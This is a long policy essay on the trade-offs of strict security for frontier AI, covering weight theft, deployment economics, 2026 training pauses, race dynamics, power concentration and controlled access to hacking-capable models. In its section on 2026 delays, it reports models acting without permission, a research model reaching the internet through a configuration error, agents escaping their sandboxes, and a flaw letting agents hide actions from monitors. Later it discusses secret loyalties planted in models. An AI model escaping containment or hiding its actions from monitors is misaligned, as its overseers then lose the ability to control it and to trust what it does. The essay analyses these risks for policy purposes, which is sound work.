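But the preparation has to start years ahead. Shielded buildings take a long time to construct, and chip makers need years to add security features to a new design. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* also estimates that securing facilities and hardware supply chains would take years. Building security in from the start is simpler and cheaper than adding it later, according to IAPS's *Accelerating AI Data Center Security*, and companies are building data centers at record speed. If preparation takes three years and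 a developer starts one year before it needs strong security, its most valuable models will be exposed for two years.

Preparation can also waste a lot of money. Nevo estimates that full-scale SL5 facilities would cost tens of billions of dollars, and some might go unused if the threat turned out smaller than expected. He would begin with small pilot sites that run models but don't train them, which seems sensible because much of the design is still uncertain. Buying items with long lead times early, such as land, shielding and chip features, makes more sense than paying for full facilities all at once.

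Waiting to activate the measures has its own risk, because a spy may steal the weights first. *Closing the AI Security Gap*, a 2026 commentary, puts frontier companies at roughly SL3, a level meant to protect against criminals and insiders rather than states. A developer that plans to activate SL5 late therefore needs stronger protection than SL3 in the meantime.

### Is a slower frontier a cost?

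Some supporters of strict security don't count every month of delay as a loss, as the analysis so far has. *Implications of the AI security gap* calls the slowdown "a minimal price to pay" for a company whose technology might cause extreme harm. Others want frontier AI to advance more slowly anyway, so they see a 25% slowdown as another reason to adopt the measures.

How much harm a slowdown would do depends on what people would gain from faster progress. IFP, an American think tank, lists economic growth, new technologies and cures for diseases among the possible benefits, and warns against slowing AI lightly. But it thinks the trade-off would look very different if companies automated most or all of AI research and this brought serious risks, so it favors deciding in advance what should trigger a slowdown. Thiergart and colleagues mainly intend SL5 for a company at a similar stage, close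 to fully automating its research. Delay may therefore do society the least harm, or even help, when strict security is most needed.

Security is a clumsy way to slow AI down because it slows only the developers careful enough to adopt it. It may also slow safety research more than other research. Much current safety work tests how the most capable models behave, which requires the wide access that strict security takes away. Suppose security rules slow capabilities work by 10% and safety work by 30%. A year of work would then produce 10.8 months of normal progress on capabilities and 8.4 months on safety. A developer could exempt its safety researchers from some of the rules, but each exempt researcher is another person a spy could bribe or deceive.

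Security is more useful for making a deliberate slowdown possible. AI Lab Watch argues that a developer whose most powerful models are easy to steal can't put much effort into safety without falling behind. With a secure six-month lead, a developer could spend four months testing a new model and still be ahead. If a rival could steal the model on the day training ends, the developer could lose that lead by spending four months on testing.

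## Does security keep useful AI from being deployed?

Strict security delays future models. It can also keep people from using existing ones, because a firm won't connect them to its sensitive systems or the developer won't release them. For firms that use AI, though, weak security may be the bigger obstacle.

### Firms that use AI

Suppose one of the three thousand clinics buys an AI assistant that can read only the appointment calendar. An intruder who takes control of it learns when patients are coming in. A more capable assistant could also write referrals and pay bills, but it would need access to the patient files and the clinic's bank account, so an intruder could do far more damage with it.

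Choi (2026), in *The Security Cost of Intelligence*, models a firm that decides how widely to use AI and how much to spend on protecting it. The firm's profit is

(θ + μ)α − α²/2 − [α/(α + d)] × λαθ − d

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| α | How widely the firm deploys AI |
| d | What it spends on security for that AI |
| θ | How capable the AI is |
| μ | How ready the firm is to use AI, for example because it has redesigned its work |
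| λ | How much damage a breach does, which is lower if the firm contains breaches well |

The first two terms are what the AI earns, and each extension to more of the firm's work earns less than the one before. The chance of a breach through the AI is α/(α + d), which rises with deployment and falls with security spending. The loss in a breach is λαθ, which includes capability because Choi assumes that firms give more capable systems wider access.

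As in Gordon and Loeb's model, the firm should stop spending on security when the next unit would no longer pay for itself. For any level of deployment, that happens when α + d = α√(λθ). Its spending and its remaining expected loss then add up to α(2√(λθ) − 1), and the most profitable level of deployment is

α = θ + μ + 1 − 2√(λθ)

This formula applies when λθ is more than 1. Below that, security spending costs more than it saves, and the best level of deployment is μ + θ(1 − λ).

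In this invented example, μ is 4 and the units are arbitrary.

| Capability (θ) | Deployment, severe breaches (λ = 4) | Profit | Deployment, contained breaches (λ = 1) | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 2 | 4 | 8 |
| 4 | 1 | 0.5 | 5 | 12.5 |
| 9 | 2 | 2 | 8 | 32 |

When breaches are severe, the firm deploys half as much AI at capability 4 as at capability 1, which Choi calls a deployment paradox. The paradox occurs only if λ is above 1, and deployment starts to rise again once θ exceeds λ. A firm facing severe breaches with a system of capability 1 should refuse every upgrade up to capability 9, because none would raise its profit.

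Breach losses, not security spending, keep deployment low. If breaches are severe and the firm spends nothing on security, it should deploy no AI at capability 4, since each unit would earn at most 8 and lose 16. Security spending raises deployment from 0 to 1, and better containment raises it to 5.

The clinic could contain a breach by giving the assistant only the access each task requires. For example, the assistant might see only the files of tomorrow's patients and prepare refunds that a person has to approve. Choi warns that a rule requiring firms to spend more on security could raise d without reducing λ, so a regulator who wants wider deployment should require containment directly.

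But better containment can increase the total harm from breaches, because the firm then uses more AI. At capability 4, lowering λ from 4 to 1 raises the firm's expected breach losses from 4 to 10. The firm is still much better off, and so is society unless outsiders lose more than twice as much as the firm does.

Even a firm with good containment may deploy too much if it ignores outsiders' losses. Suppose outsiders lose as much as the firm does. At capability 4, with λ at 1, the firm would choose a deployment of 5, but the best level for society is about 3.3. If a regulator can limit deployment but can't make the firm spend more on security, the best limit is 3.

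### What Choi assumes

The paradox depends on access growing with capability, which Choi did not measure. Choi says no existing dataset records how much authority firms give to AI systems of different abilities. If the clinic gave a better assistant no more access than the old one, the paradox would weaken or disappear.

Choi uses IBM's figures for the average cost of a breach in 2024, which was $9.77 million in healthcare and $3.48 million in retail. On these figures, a retailer should accept an upgrade that a healthcare company should refuse. However, Choi scales breach costs so that the global average equals 1, and the paradox can occur only above 1. Choi acknowledges that healthcare is above this threshold partly because of the scaling. The figures illustrate the model and are not estimates of how much AI hospitals should use.

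The model also leaves out attackers who respond to the firm's choices, competitors who might push the firm to deploy too much, and AI that helps with defense. Leaving out defensive AI probably makes the paradox look worse than it is, since a more capable AI might also be better at noticing an intruder.

### What developers delayed in 2026

Frontier developers stopped or postponed a lot of work in the second half of 2026, but only some of it for security reasons. Other delays were due to alignment problems, because models kept acting without permission. The table shows the status of this work in early December.

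| What the company delayed | Length | Main reason | Had it ended? |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: reinforcement learning on models meant for release | Two weeks, announced 18 August | Security | Yes |
| OpenAI: its largest planned training run | Until 28 August | Security and alignment | Yes |
| OpenAI: training and internal use of its most capable models | 11 days, until 1 October | Security | Yes |
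| OpenAI: release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Announced 28 September | Mostly alignment | A successor came out on 17 November |
| Anthropic: outside cyber evaluations and riskier training environments | Several weeks, announced 31 August | Security, after break-ins during tests | Temporary, but end date unclear |
| Anthropic: first training stage of its next model | At least six weeks, from November to January | Security and alignment | No |
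| Anthropic: general release of some new models | Announced 30 November, no fixed length | Misuse | No |

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes an emergency stop right after the Hugging Face incident, when researchers temporarily could not run frontier models in jobs that executed code or used tools with internet access. OpenAI soon restored a limited way to run code, then checked the jobs one by one.

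The two-week pause applied to reinforcement learning, the stage of training when a model attempts tasks and receives scores. OpenAI used the time to strengthen its research environments and extend its monitoring. Smaller training runs and evaluations continued, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). The largest run had to wait for more evidence that the model behaved as intended, and OpenAI restarted it on 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra* (September 2026).

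OpenAI had also concluded on 7 August that its next model, Astra, might reach the Critical level of hacking ability in the company's safety rules. It paused many Astra jobs until it could move them to stricter environments, starting with safety research. Even so, OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, as AFP reported in *OpenAI Begins Rollout of New Powerful AI Model GPT-6 Astra*. Axios reported that only a small group of testers would get its full hacking abilities. This restriction affected security researchers outside the group much more than people who wanted the model for ordinary programming, who lost little.

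Later in September, one of OpenAI's research models used a configuration error to gain limited access to the internet, and the company paused again. ANI's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that OpenAI had teams of agents try to break out of its research environments. The agents found previously unknown flaws that let them leave their sandboxes, move between systems and reach the internet. If 100,000 chips costing $2 an hour each had stood idle for the 11-day pause, OpenAI would have wasted about $53 million, though it could have used some of them for other work.

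The pause also helped people outside OpenAI. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), OpenAI found a serious flaw in Brotli, a data compression tool that much of the web's software uses. Brotli's programmers had corrected the underlying mistake in February without knowing it was dangerous, but they didn't release a new version until after OpenAI's report.

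Resuming work did not prove that the systems were secure. In October, METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organization, reported that a pilot review earlier in the year had found several more weaknesses. Agents could have used one of them to hide hundreds of actions from OpenAI's monitors. OpenAI said it had fixed all the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but the reviewers had not checked the fixes.

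The delay of GPT-6.1 Astra was mainly an alignment issue, although news reports described it as a security decision. According to Beaumont's *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (2026), the model had become more persistent at finishing tasks, and OpenAI had to weigh this against unauthorized behavior. Better security for OpenAI's research computers would not have made the model safe to release. Customers got GPT-6.2 Astra seven weeks later, according to Exame's *Novas IAs já são poderosas demais para serem lançadas* (2026).

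### Anthropic's longer delay

Anthropic postponed pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns patterns from huge amounts of data. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the company wanted time to improve the security of its model weights and the model's alignment, and that no incident had caused the delay. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes his explanation that a six-week delay is "very substantial" because American developers are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models.

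A six-week delay would use up about 23% of a six-month lead. If Anthropic wanted only to protect that lead, the delay would have to make a theft that wiped out the lead at least 23 percentage points less likely. That would be a lot to expect from six weeks of work, so the case for the delay depends heavily on its other benefits, such as better alignment and less danger to the people a thief might attack.

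Anthropic has set up restricted computing environments for its most sensitive weights and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems, according to Business Today's *Anthropic delays next AI model training by six weeks*. Smaller research projects continue during the training delay, which the company may extend if it isn't satisfied by January.

Outsiders can't check much of this. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* points out that only Anthropic knew the original start date and only it will decide when the work is good enough. The writer still believes there was some delay, because the company's October share prospectus mentioned one of more than a month and a false statement there would carry legal risk. The prospectus gave protection against weight theft as the reason.

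Anthropic also kept releasing products: Claude Opus 5.5 in September, then Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November. Its largest known deployment delay was earlier that year, when it held Mythos back from February to June, though vetted users had a preview version for part of that time. Tech Trenches quotes Amodei's estimate that Anthropic probably lost "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead" because of the delay.

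Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* reports that Amodei called the recent setbacks "costly delays". OpenAI also wrote of great cost and delays, but neither company has published a figure for the cost.

Monitoring continues to use computing power after the pauses end. OpenAI estimates that it adds roughly 20% to the computing used by the models being monitored, although the share varies a lot between jobs. With a fixed supply of chips, a developer with this overhead on every job could run about 17% fewer agents. Over several years, that reduction may matter more than an 11-day pause.

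### The argument from lost benefits

Delaying useful AI also harms people. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) writes that AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years. His father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. If AI leads to a treatment that saves 100,000 lives a year, and security delays it by six weeks, about 11,500 more people die, and working faster afterwards can't undo those deaths.

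In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) accepts this drawback and still wants to slow AI development. He rejects a complete stop as "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build advanced AI first, but argues for enough time to develop it safely. He has commercial reasons to talk up both AI's benefits and his company's caution. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) complains that Amodei asserts, without arguing for it, that AI will turn out well if everyone does their job.

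But a delay in training doesn't delay every benefit by the same amount. A new drug still needs trials, which can take years, and a hospital may need longer to install a new AI system than the developer needed to secure it. The argument is strongest for uses that need the newest model, and weaker for the many that an existing model can already handle.

A model can also be useful before its release. Exame reports that the mathematician Levent Alpöge presented a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an unsolved problem about prime numbers, with help from a research version of Claude. Specialists in computer-checked mathematics said they had verified it. A developer could similarly let medical researchers use a model that it considers too dangerous to sell, although few researchers would have access.

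The public could lose far more if some models are never released. Employees of OpenAI and Anthropic told Axios that this might happen to some of the next models, which are better than any released system at mathematics and science but harder to control. If Amodei is right about AI's benefits, that would be an enormous loss. But the main obstacle is alignment, so spending less on security would not make these models fit for release.

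### Delay before an incident or after one

Supporters of security reply that an incident can delay deployment longer than preventing the incident would have. In the example of the new treatment, suppose a disaster led governments to ban the relevant AI research for five years. The ban would lead to 500,000 deaths. A six-week delay would therefore be worthwhile if it lowered the chance of such a disaster by more than 2.3 percentage points, but nobody knows whether it would.

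OpenAI's experience is a smaller example. If its largest run would otherwise have started on 20 July, when the company traced the Hugging Face attack to its own agents, the run was delayed by 39 days. Staff had noticed the warning signs in June. Stopping for a week then to repair the test environment would have been worthwhile if it had lowered the chance of the later delay by more than 18 percentage points. A reduction that large seems likely, given how much was already going wrong.

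However, OpenAI spent some of those 39 days on safeguards it would have needed eventually, so the incident did not cause the whole delay. Anthropic's planned delay of at least six weeks is also slightly longer than 39 days. The 2026 cases therefore don't show that prevention always takes less time.

Prevention is easier to plan than incident response. Anthropic could choose when to start and which projects to continue. OpenAI had to interrupt research across its clusters, investigate months of its agents' activity and warn the organizations the agents might have affected. A count of lost training days also leaves out the harm to those organizations.

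### What surveys can tell us

A 2026 survey by the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry group, suggests that security is not keeping many firms from using AI, since firms more often give it too much access than too little. Choi reports the survey's finding that 74% of organizations give AI agents more access than they need, while only 22% apply their access rules consistently. In addition, 79% say that agents create routes into their systems that are hard to monitor, so these firms seem to need better control more than they need encouragement. But the figures don't show how many firms decided against AI agents because they feared a breach.

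IBM found in 2025 that 97% of organizations with an AI-related security incident lacked proper controls on access to their AI. This figure alone doesn't show that the controls prevent incidents, because organizations without an incident may have lacked them just as often.

Choi suggests a better test, which is to follow firms as AI improves and compare those that would lose a lot in a breach with those that would lose little. If Choi is right, deployment should level off or fall at firms with a lot to lose and weak controls, and keep rising at similar firms with strong controls. If it keeps rising at both groups, poor containment isn't limiting deployment. Researchers would need to know how much access each firm gives its AI, which few firms seem to track.

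## Does protecting model weights concentrate power?

A developer whose lead can't be stolen has time to test its models, but it can also keep whatever power those models bring. In *Hot Take*, Peter Jordan therefore doubts that better security at AI companies is an improvement. He imagines two extremes. If anyone could steal any trained model, training one would bring no profit or military advantage, and only philanthropists would pay for it. If theft were impossible, the first company or country to build AGI (artificial general intelligence, AI that can do roughly any mental work a person can) could dominate everyone else, so everyone would have a strong reason to race. The real world lies between these extremes, and he suspects that each step toward better security encourages racing.

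The next step in the argument is that strong security is so expensive that it favors the largest companies or a single government-backed project. The last is that strong security depends on secrecy, which leaves few employees, journalists or regulators able to see whether those developers are misusing their models.

### Who gains from a theft?

Security alone doesn't keep a leading developer ahead. A rival can train its own model, hire engineers who remember the leader's methods, or train on the outputs of the leader's model. Amodei estimates that American developers are rarely more than a few months apart, which suggests that rivals usually catch up quickly.

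A lead could last much longer once AI does most AI research. Suppose a developer is six months ahead when its models start to double the speed of its research. A year later it has done two years' work, and its lead over a rival working at the old speed has grown to 18 months. If the rival steals the model on the first day and has enough chips to run it, the lead disappears.

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, says in *Situational Awareness* (2024) that a theft like this by China is perhaps the scenario that worries him most. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that if rivals can steal models or attack the leader's systems, the leader will find it harder to win a decisive advantage, so countries should expect to gain somewhat less from racing. The paper acknowledges that developers may learn to stop such attacks reliably with help from AI.

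*Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (2024) describes role-playing games in which theft of weights or algorithmic insights was among the most common events. Players who had neglected security often discovered late in the game that their earlier successes might have been for nothing. The games show that players expect theft to be tempting, but a player who orders a theft faces no real-world risk, and the games don't measure how often a real attempt would succeed.

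Stealing model weights spreads power only to those able to steal them. After a foreign intelligence agency copies a model, two organizations have it instead of one, and the public has no more access than before. A thief also needs chips to run the model, and with a tenth as many as the developer, can run only a tenth as many copies. A copy in Beijing would also do little to stop an American chief executive or president from misusing the original at home.

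People in other countries might still prefer two powerful states to one. That is a serious reason to worry about perfect security, but it applies only if whoever steals the weights would act as a counterweight rather than a second danger, so it doesn't apply to theft by a criminal gang.

Governments have more direct ways to stop a leading AI developer from pulling too far ahead. *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), a rough research note from Forethought, an organization that studies advanced AI, suggests requiring the leader to sell cheap access to models close to its best. The leader could also be required to sell competitors the weights of models trained with a tenth as much effective compute (computing power adjusted for better algorithms). If effective compute grew tenfold a year, this would keep competitors within about a year of the leader. But each sale would create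 another copy of the weights that could be stolen.

### Does a secure lead make rivals race?

The claim about racing is easiest to check with a little algebra. Two countries are trying to build AGI first. A country gets W if it alone has AGI, L if only its rival does, and S if both do. Whoever loses the race has a chance t of stealing the winner's system. The winner can then expect (1 − t)W + tS and the loser (1 − t)L + tS, so winning is better than losing by

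(1 − t)(W − L)

S drops out because both countries get it after a theft. If better security lowers t from 50% to 10%, the stakes rise by 80%. Winning becomes more valuable and losing becomes worse, so Jordan is right about that part.

But higher stakes lead to more haste only if haste would change who wins. Suppose W is 100 and L is 0, and skipping safety tests raises a country's chance of winning by 20 percentage points when the two countries are level, but by only 2 when one is a year ahead. The table gives the expected gain from skipping the tests.

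| | Nobody can steal the finished system | The loser has a 50% chance of stealing it |
|---|---|---|
| One country is a year ahead | 2 | 1 |
| An earlier theft has made them level | 20 | 10 |

Protecting the finished system doubles the incentive to rush, while protecting the leader's advantage before then cuts it by 90%. The worst combination is to let early models leak and then protect the last one perfectly. Adopting SL5 late could have this effect, creating an even race in which the winner keeps everything.

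These numbers are invented, and security looks good under them because the leader starts far ahead. If the rivals are already level, better security only makes the temptation worse. American companies are close to level with each other, but they have less to fear from theft by each other than by a foreign state, since a court could stop a domestic competitor from selling a stolen model. Security against foreign spies should therefore matter more for the race with China than for the race among American companies.

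Forethought similarly concludes that stronger security effectively lengthens the American lead over China, which "probably reduces racing". Aschenbrenner thinks a lead of one or two years would leave a reasonable margin for safety work, while a lead of one or two months would leave none. Both argue from plausible incentives, since nobody has been able to compare races to AGI with and without good security. The leader might also waste the extra time. A government that has justified its AI program by the need to beat China may find it politically difficult to slow down, even with a comfortable lead.

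Jordan points out a problem with his own theory. He thinks states could almost certainly steal models from the three leading companies, so investors should have little reason to pay for AGI. Yet OpenAI had raised $40 billion in its latest funding round when he wrote, and he admits he can't explain why investors paid.

One explanation is that a developer can recover its training costs before anyone steals the model. If a model costs $2 billion to train and earns $500 million a month after running costs, it pays for itself in four months. The prospect of a foreign agency copying it in the sixth month wouldn't deter investors, and the agency probably wouldn't sell the model to the developer's customers anyway. Weak security therefore seems to restrain companies very little. It might restrain a government more, because a government that wants military superiority gains much less from a system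 its rival also has.

Jordan also leaves misuse out of his argument, and says the case for more security is much stronger for anyone who mainly worries about misuse.

### Can only the largest developers afford it?

If strict security costs $5 billion regardless of a company's size, it adds 5% to the budget of a developer that spends $100 billion and 50% to the budget of one that spends $10 billion. The smaller company may stop developing frontier models or sell itself to a larger one. This is the most straightforward way for security to concentrate power, and it doesn't require AGI or a race between states.

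How much strict security concentrates power depends on how many companies could compete without it. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Forethought, 2025) reports that only three companies had ever led the rankings on one difficult science test by April 2025: OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. It also cites an estimate that the largest training run would cost more than $1 billion by the start of 2027. The price of chips had therefore excluded nearly everyone before strict security became an issue.

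Security rules could still reduce the number of frontier developers, say from five to three. They would do less harm if they applied only to the most capable models, since a company two years behind has less worth stealing. But a smaller company would then face a large bill just as it caught up. The shared security tools that Brundage wants governments to help fund would reduce that bill.

### One secure project or several?

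Some people want to go further and merge the Western companies' AGI work into one project under government protection. Aschenbrenner says that private companies can't reach the necessary level of security without government help. He cites one unnamed security expert, who judged in 2024 that even after a private crash program, China could probably still steal AGI weights if it made the theft its top priority. The expert thought that getting the chance of theft below 10% would more or less require a government project. The SL5 Task Force still hopes that companies can manage with private vetting.

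A simple argument for merging developers into a single project is that it would make losing model weights less likely. If three developers have equally good models and each has an independent 20% chance of losing its weights, the chance that at least one of them does is 49%, compared with 20% for a single project with the same security. To match the single project, each of the three developers would have to reduce its own chance to about 7%.

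Forethought doubts that the comparison is so simple, because attackers would respond to a merger. A single project would be a more valuable target and might prompt China to attack earlier and harder. In the example, merging would no longer improve security if these attacks raised the project's chance of theft from 20% to more than 49%. If the government also hired far more people than the three companies combined, spies would have more people to bribe. Forethought thinks the government could instead provide or require strong security at several companies.

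The effect on the race with China is just as unclear. Pooling the companies' chips would speed up the American project, while bureaucracy and the loss of competing ideas would slow it down. China might respond by merging its own projects.

Merging AI projects into one would more clearly concentrate power. Competing developers have experts who can recognize misconduct at another company and a reason to expose it. They also have to sell good models to the public, because otherwise a competitor will. A single project would have no competitors, and it would probably be closer to the president. Lawmakers could require it to share access and accept oversight, but Forethought asks what would stop a very powerful project from ignoring those rules. Its best guess is that merging would do more harm than good, mainly because of this concentration of power, but it stresses its uncertainty. *ai centralization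 and the one ring* makes a deliberately one-sided case against a single project, but still notes that separate projects may find it harder to agree on high safety standards.

Forethought also mentions a compromise in which a central project would do only the first stage of training and the safety tests, and private companies would adapt and sell the models. The most expensive security would then be needed mainly in one place, and several companies would still compete for customers. However, the central project would have to stay within its limits, and nobody has shown how to guarantee that.

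Ackerman (2026), in *No Bailouts, Just Confiscations*, wants the government to take over the AI companies, whose work he considers deeply dangerous. R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) opposes government control. A government that owned the companies could order strict security at all of them, but it would also hold the models that the security protects.

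### Locks that also stop the chief executive

According to Forethought's report on coups, a small group of insiders with sole access to superhuman AI could use the AI's skill at strategy, hacking and weapons design to seize power, even in an established democracy. Security can help create this exclusive access. As models become more dangerous, companies restrict who may use them, and the restrictions may not apply to the chief executive. Heads of state could demand access on national security grounds. Once AI can replace the researchers, few other people may need access.

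The same report recommends strong information security as a protection against coups. The two positions are consistent because security can prevent people from secretly changing a model or using a version without safety restrictions, as well as from copying it. Banerjee and Aarne (2026), in *AI Integrity*, call protection against copying "confidentiality" and protection against tampering "integrity", and they think governments and companies neglect integrity.

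Suppose a chief executive wants the next model to be secretly loyal to him while appearing to serve every customer. He may succeed if he only needs one obedient engineer to make the change. But he needs many more accomplices if a separate team has to approve the change, other people review the code, and a log records who asked for it. The same controls would hinder a foreign spy who wanted to tamper with the model.

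These controls only work if the chief executive can't switch them off. Banerjee and Aarne warn that senior leaders can often override security controls, explain away unusual access as a business need, and influence internal reviews. They cite Enron, Theranos and Volkswagen's emissions fraud as examples of what can happen when powerful leaders aren't accountable. Forethought therefore wants security that works even against the most senior insiders, and *A research agenda for secret loyalties* also recommends access rules that executives must follow.

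The coup is still conjecture. Forethought's scenarios are fictional, and in 2025 it wrote that they would require AI far beyond the systems of the time. *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat* reports that simple secret loyalties are already possible in existing models, which is some evidence for one part of the story. But this laboratory finding is little help in estimating how likely a chief executive is to try it.

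Whether strong security makes insiders more dangerous depends on who else can see what they do.

| Security | Outside oversight | Danger from thieves | Danger from the developer's leaders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | No | High | High: few controls, and outsiders learn of misuse mainly through leaks |
| Weak | Yes | High | Lower: auditors may notice misuse, but tampering is easy |
| Strong | No | Lower | High: leaders may have sole access, and secrecy hides what they do with it |
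| Strong | Yes | Lower | Lowest: misuse takes several people, and outsiders can look for it |

Critics of weight security are mostly worried about strong security without oversight. For someone who fears the developer's leaders more than foreign spies, this could be worse than weak security, which lets more employees see what is going on and tell a journalist. But weakening security would let thieves in and still leave few controls on the leaders. Adding oversight is a better remedy because it deals with the leaders directly.

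### Keeping the weights secret but not the conduct

Oversight would be impossible if outsiders had to hold the weights to know what a developer was doing with them. Mostly they don't.

Requiring several people to approve access is the simplest safeguard. If one in fifty senior employees would agree to help with tampering, requiring one approval stops it 98% of the time, and requiring two independent approvals stops it 99.96% of the time. The second approval adds almost no protection if the chief executive chooses both approvers and can fire them. At least one approver should answer to someone else, such as an independent board.

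The records of these approvals can go to people who never see the model. Forethought wants developers to tell trusted outsiders who uses their most capable systems, for what purpose and with how much computing power. It also recommends taking a digital fingerprint of the weights right after training and storing copies in several places. The fingerprint is a short number calculated from the whole file, and it changes if anyone alters the file. An outsider who can trust the calculation can confirm that the model hasn't changed without learning anything useful about the weights. But comparing fingerprints can't detect a secret loyalty added during training.

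Auditors need access to information inside the company. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes letting independent auditors interview staff and examine a model's inner workings, its training, the company's use of computing and the records of its decisions. Some auditors could read the most sensitive material only on the company's premises, under a strict confidentiality agreement. The public would get the conclusions, with secrets removed, while the board and sometimes a regulator would get the full report.

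Current audits are much weaker than this. Brundage and colleagues define four levels of assurance, and the best audits in early 2026 reached only the lowest. An audit at the highest level could rule out serious deception by the company, but the top two levels aren't feasible yet. This matters because a chief executive who had planted a secret loyalty would also be deceiving the auditors. Auditors may also have less capable AI tools than the company they are checking.

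Still, limited access can be useful. METR's short investigation of the Hugging Face attack was enough for it to dispute OpenAI's account. But METR was studying the behavior of AI agents, and OpenAI's leaders had invited it in. Investigating the leaders themselves with limited access would be harder.

Townhall's opinion column *Don't Pace the Frontier. Point It at Cancer* (2026) reports that the leading developers have since agreed, in a voluntary accord with the White House, to let outside evaluators work inside their companies. It suggests using these evaluators to check how each company divides its computing power between outside users and its own research. This would reveal part of what Forethought wants outsiders to know. The checks would be much less useful if a company could remove evaluators who asked about its chief executive.

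Employees may notice misconduct that auditors miss, so Forethought recommends giving them secure ways to report it and protecting them by law from retaliation. An engineer could use a confidential channel to a regulator or legislative committee to report that someone had bypassed the approval rules, without publishing any technical secrets.

But people can only report what they can see. If one team prepares the training data, another runs the training, and neither may look at the other's work, each may see only a harmless-looking part of a harmful change. Forethought wants different teams to handle different stages so that they can check each other. The strictest compartments, such as those in RAND's level 5 protections for algorithmic insights, could prevent those checks. Somebody whose job is to look for misuse needs permission to see across the compartments.

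Each person with that permission is also someone a spy could bribe. If 50 employees can see a developer's most sensitive work and the developer adds five auditors with the same access, there are 10% more people a spy could target. That added risk seems reasonable in exchange for a check on the 50 employees, especially since many auditors could work from logs and interviews without access to the weights.

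## Who gains when AI skilled at hacking is reserved for chosen defenders?

A developer's leaders also have power over people outside the company, because they decide who may use models very good at hacking. A bank that gets such a model early can find the flaws in its own systems before thieves do, but if it has to wait, it may be searching at the same time as they are. Anthropic and OpenAI have both been deciding this for thousands of organizations since early 2026.

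### Differential access

The policy behind these choices is called differential access and dates from mid-2025. A developer tries to give defenders an advantage over attackers by controlling who gets which abilities. How strict the controls should be depends on how much damage the model could do.

| Approach | Suitable for | What the developer does |
|---|---|---|
| Promote access | Models that add little danger, for example because open-weight models are already as good | Releases the model widely and may subsidize defenders who use it |
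| Manage access | Models with medium or fairly high risk | Checks who users are, limits what each may do and monitors them |
| Deny by default | Models that could give many people the abilities of a state's hackers | Admits a few vetted defenders, or runs tests for them without giving them the model |

Even under deny by default, some defenders should benefit, since attackers may steal a similar model or build their own.

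The developer then has to choose defenders based on how much other people depend on them and whether they can use a dangerous tool safely. Keystone defenders, such as large software suppliers and security companies, do well on both counts. Hospitals and water utilities are critical but often lack skilled staff. Independent researchers and start-ups are less critical, but one of them may protect thousands of others by finding a flaw or building a tool. Admitting only keystone defenders carries the least risk of misuse, but hospitals and water utilities would then need help from someone else.

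### Project Glasswing

Anthropic at first came close to denying access to Claude Mythos Preview by default. According to its *Project Glasswing* (2026), eleven partners got the model at the launch on 7 April: Amazon Web Services, Apple, Broadcom, Cisco, CrowdStrike, Google, JPMorgan Chase, the Linux Foundation, Microsoft, Nvidia and Palo Alto Networks. More than 40 other organizations that build or maintain critical software also got it. Anthropic promised up to $100 million in usage credits and gave $4 million to open-source groups.

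In June, Anthropic admitted about 150 more organizations to Project Glasswing, from over 15 countries and many of them in power, water and health care. Each had to meet Anthropic's security requirements and have code that could cause a catastrophe if successfully attacked. For most of them, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people, according to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026). SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026) cites a Financial Times report that NATO and the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, also received access.

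A firm that sells appointment software to 3,000 clinics would probably not have qualified as a chosen defender. If each clinic has 3,000 patients, an attack on the firm would affect nine million people.

Smaller companies first got a real chance to use Mythos 5 in August, when Anthropic let business customers on its Enterprise plan scan their own code with it. Customers receive a list of flaws and suggested patches but can't give the model instructions. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) argues that this is much safer than direct access because a criminal can't steer the model toward an exploit. A criminal could still try to scan somebody else's code, so the tool's safety depends on customers scanning only code they own.

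Direct access widened on 6 October. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) now has three tiers, all of which include the Mythos models.

| | Defense Access | Red Team Access | Specialized Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main uses | Checking flaws, studying malicious software, responding to break-ins | Writing exploits and staging authorized attacks | Staging attacks on systems such as power grids |
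| Who may apply | Organizations and individuals | Organizations | Organizations |
| Most users per organization | No set limit | 75 | 25 |
| Target for a decision | Two days | Two weeks, but currently longer | None |

Individuals must show a government ID and may have to take a live selfie. A security-testing firm applying for Red Team Access needs proof of its work, such as a recent credit for discovering a published vulnerability. A small firm without such proof must have been in business for at least a year and employ two certified testers, among other conditions. Independent researchers can't get this tier.

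Anthropic works with the US government to review every application for Specialized Access. Existing Glasswing members move into that tier, so the organizations that entered first keep the widest permissions.

### Trusted Access for Cyber and Daybreak

OpenAI's *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026), published a week after Glasswing began, objects to any attempt to "centrally decide who gets to defend themselves" and calls for access to depend on objective tests that software can apply automatically. The company's Trusted Access for Cyber program had started in February with identity checks for individuals. In April, OpenAI planned to admit thousands of people and hundreds of teams, while Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026) put the number of organizations getting Mythos Preview at about 40.

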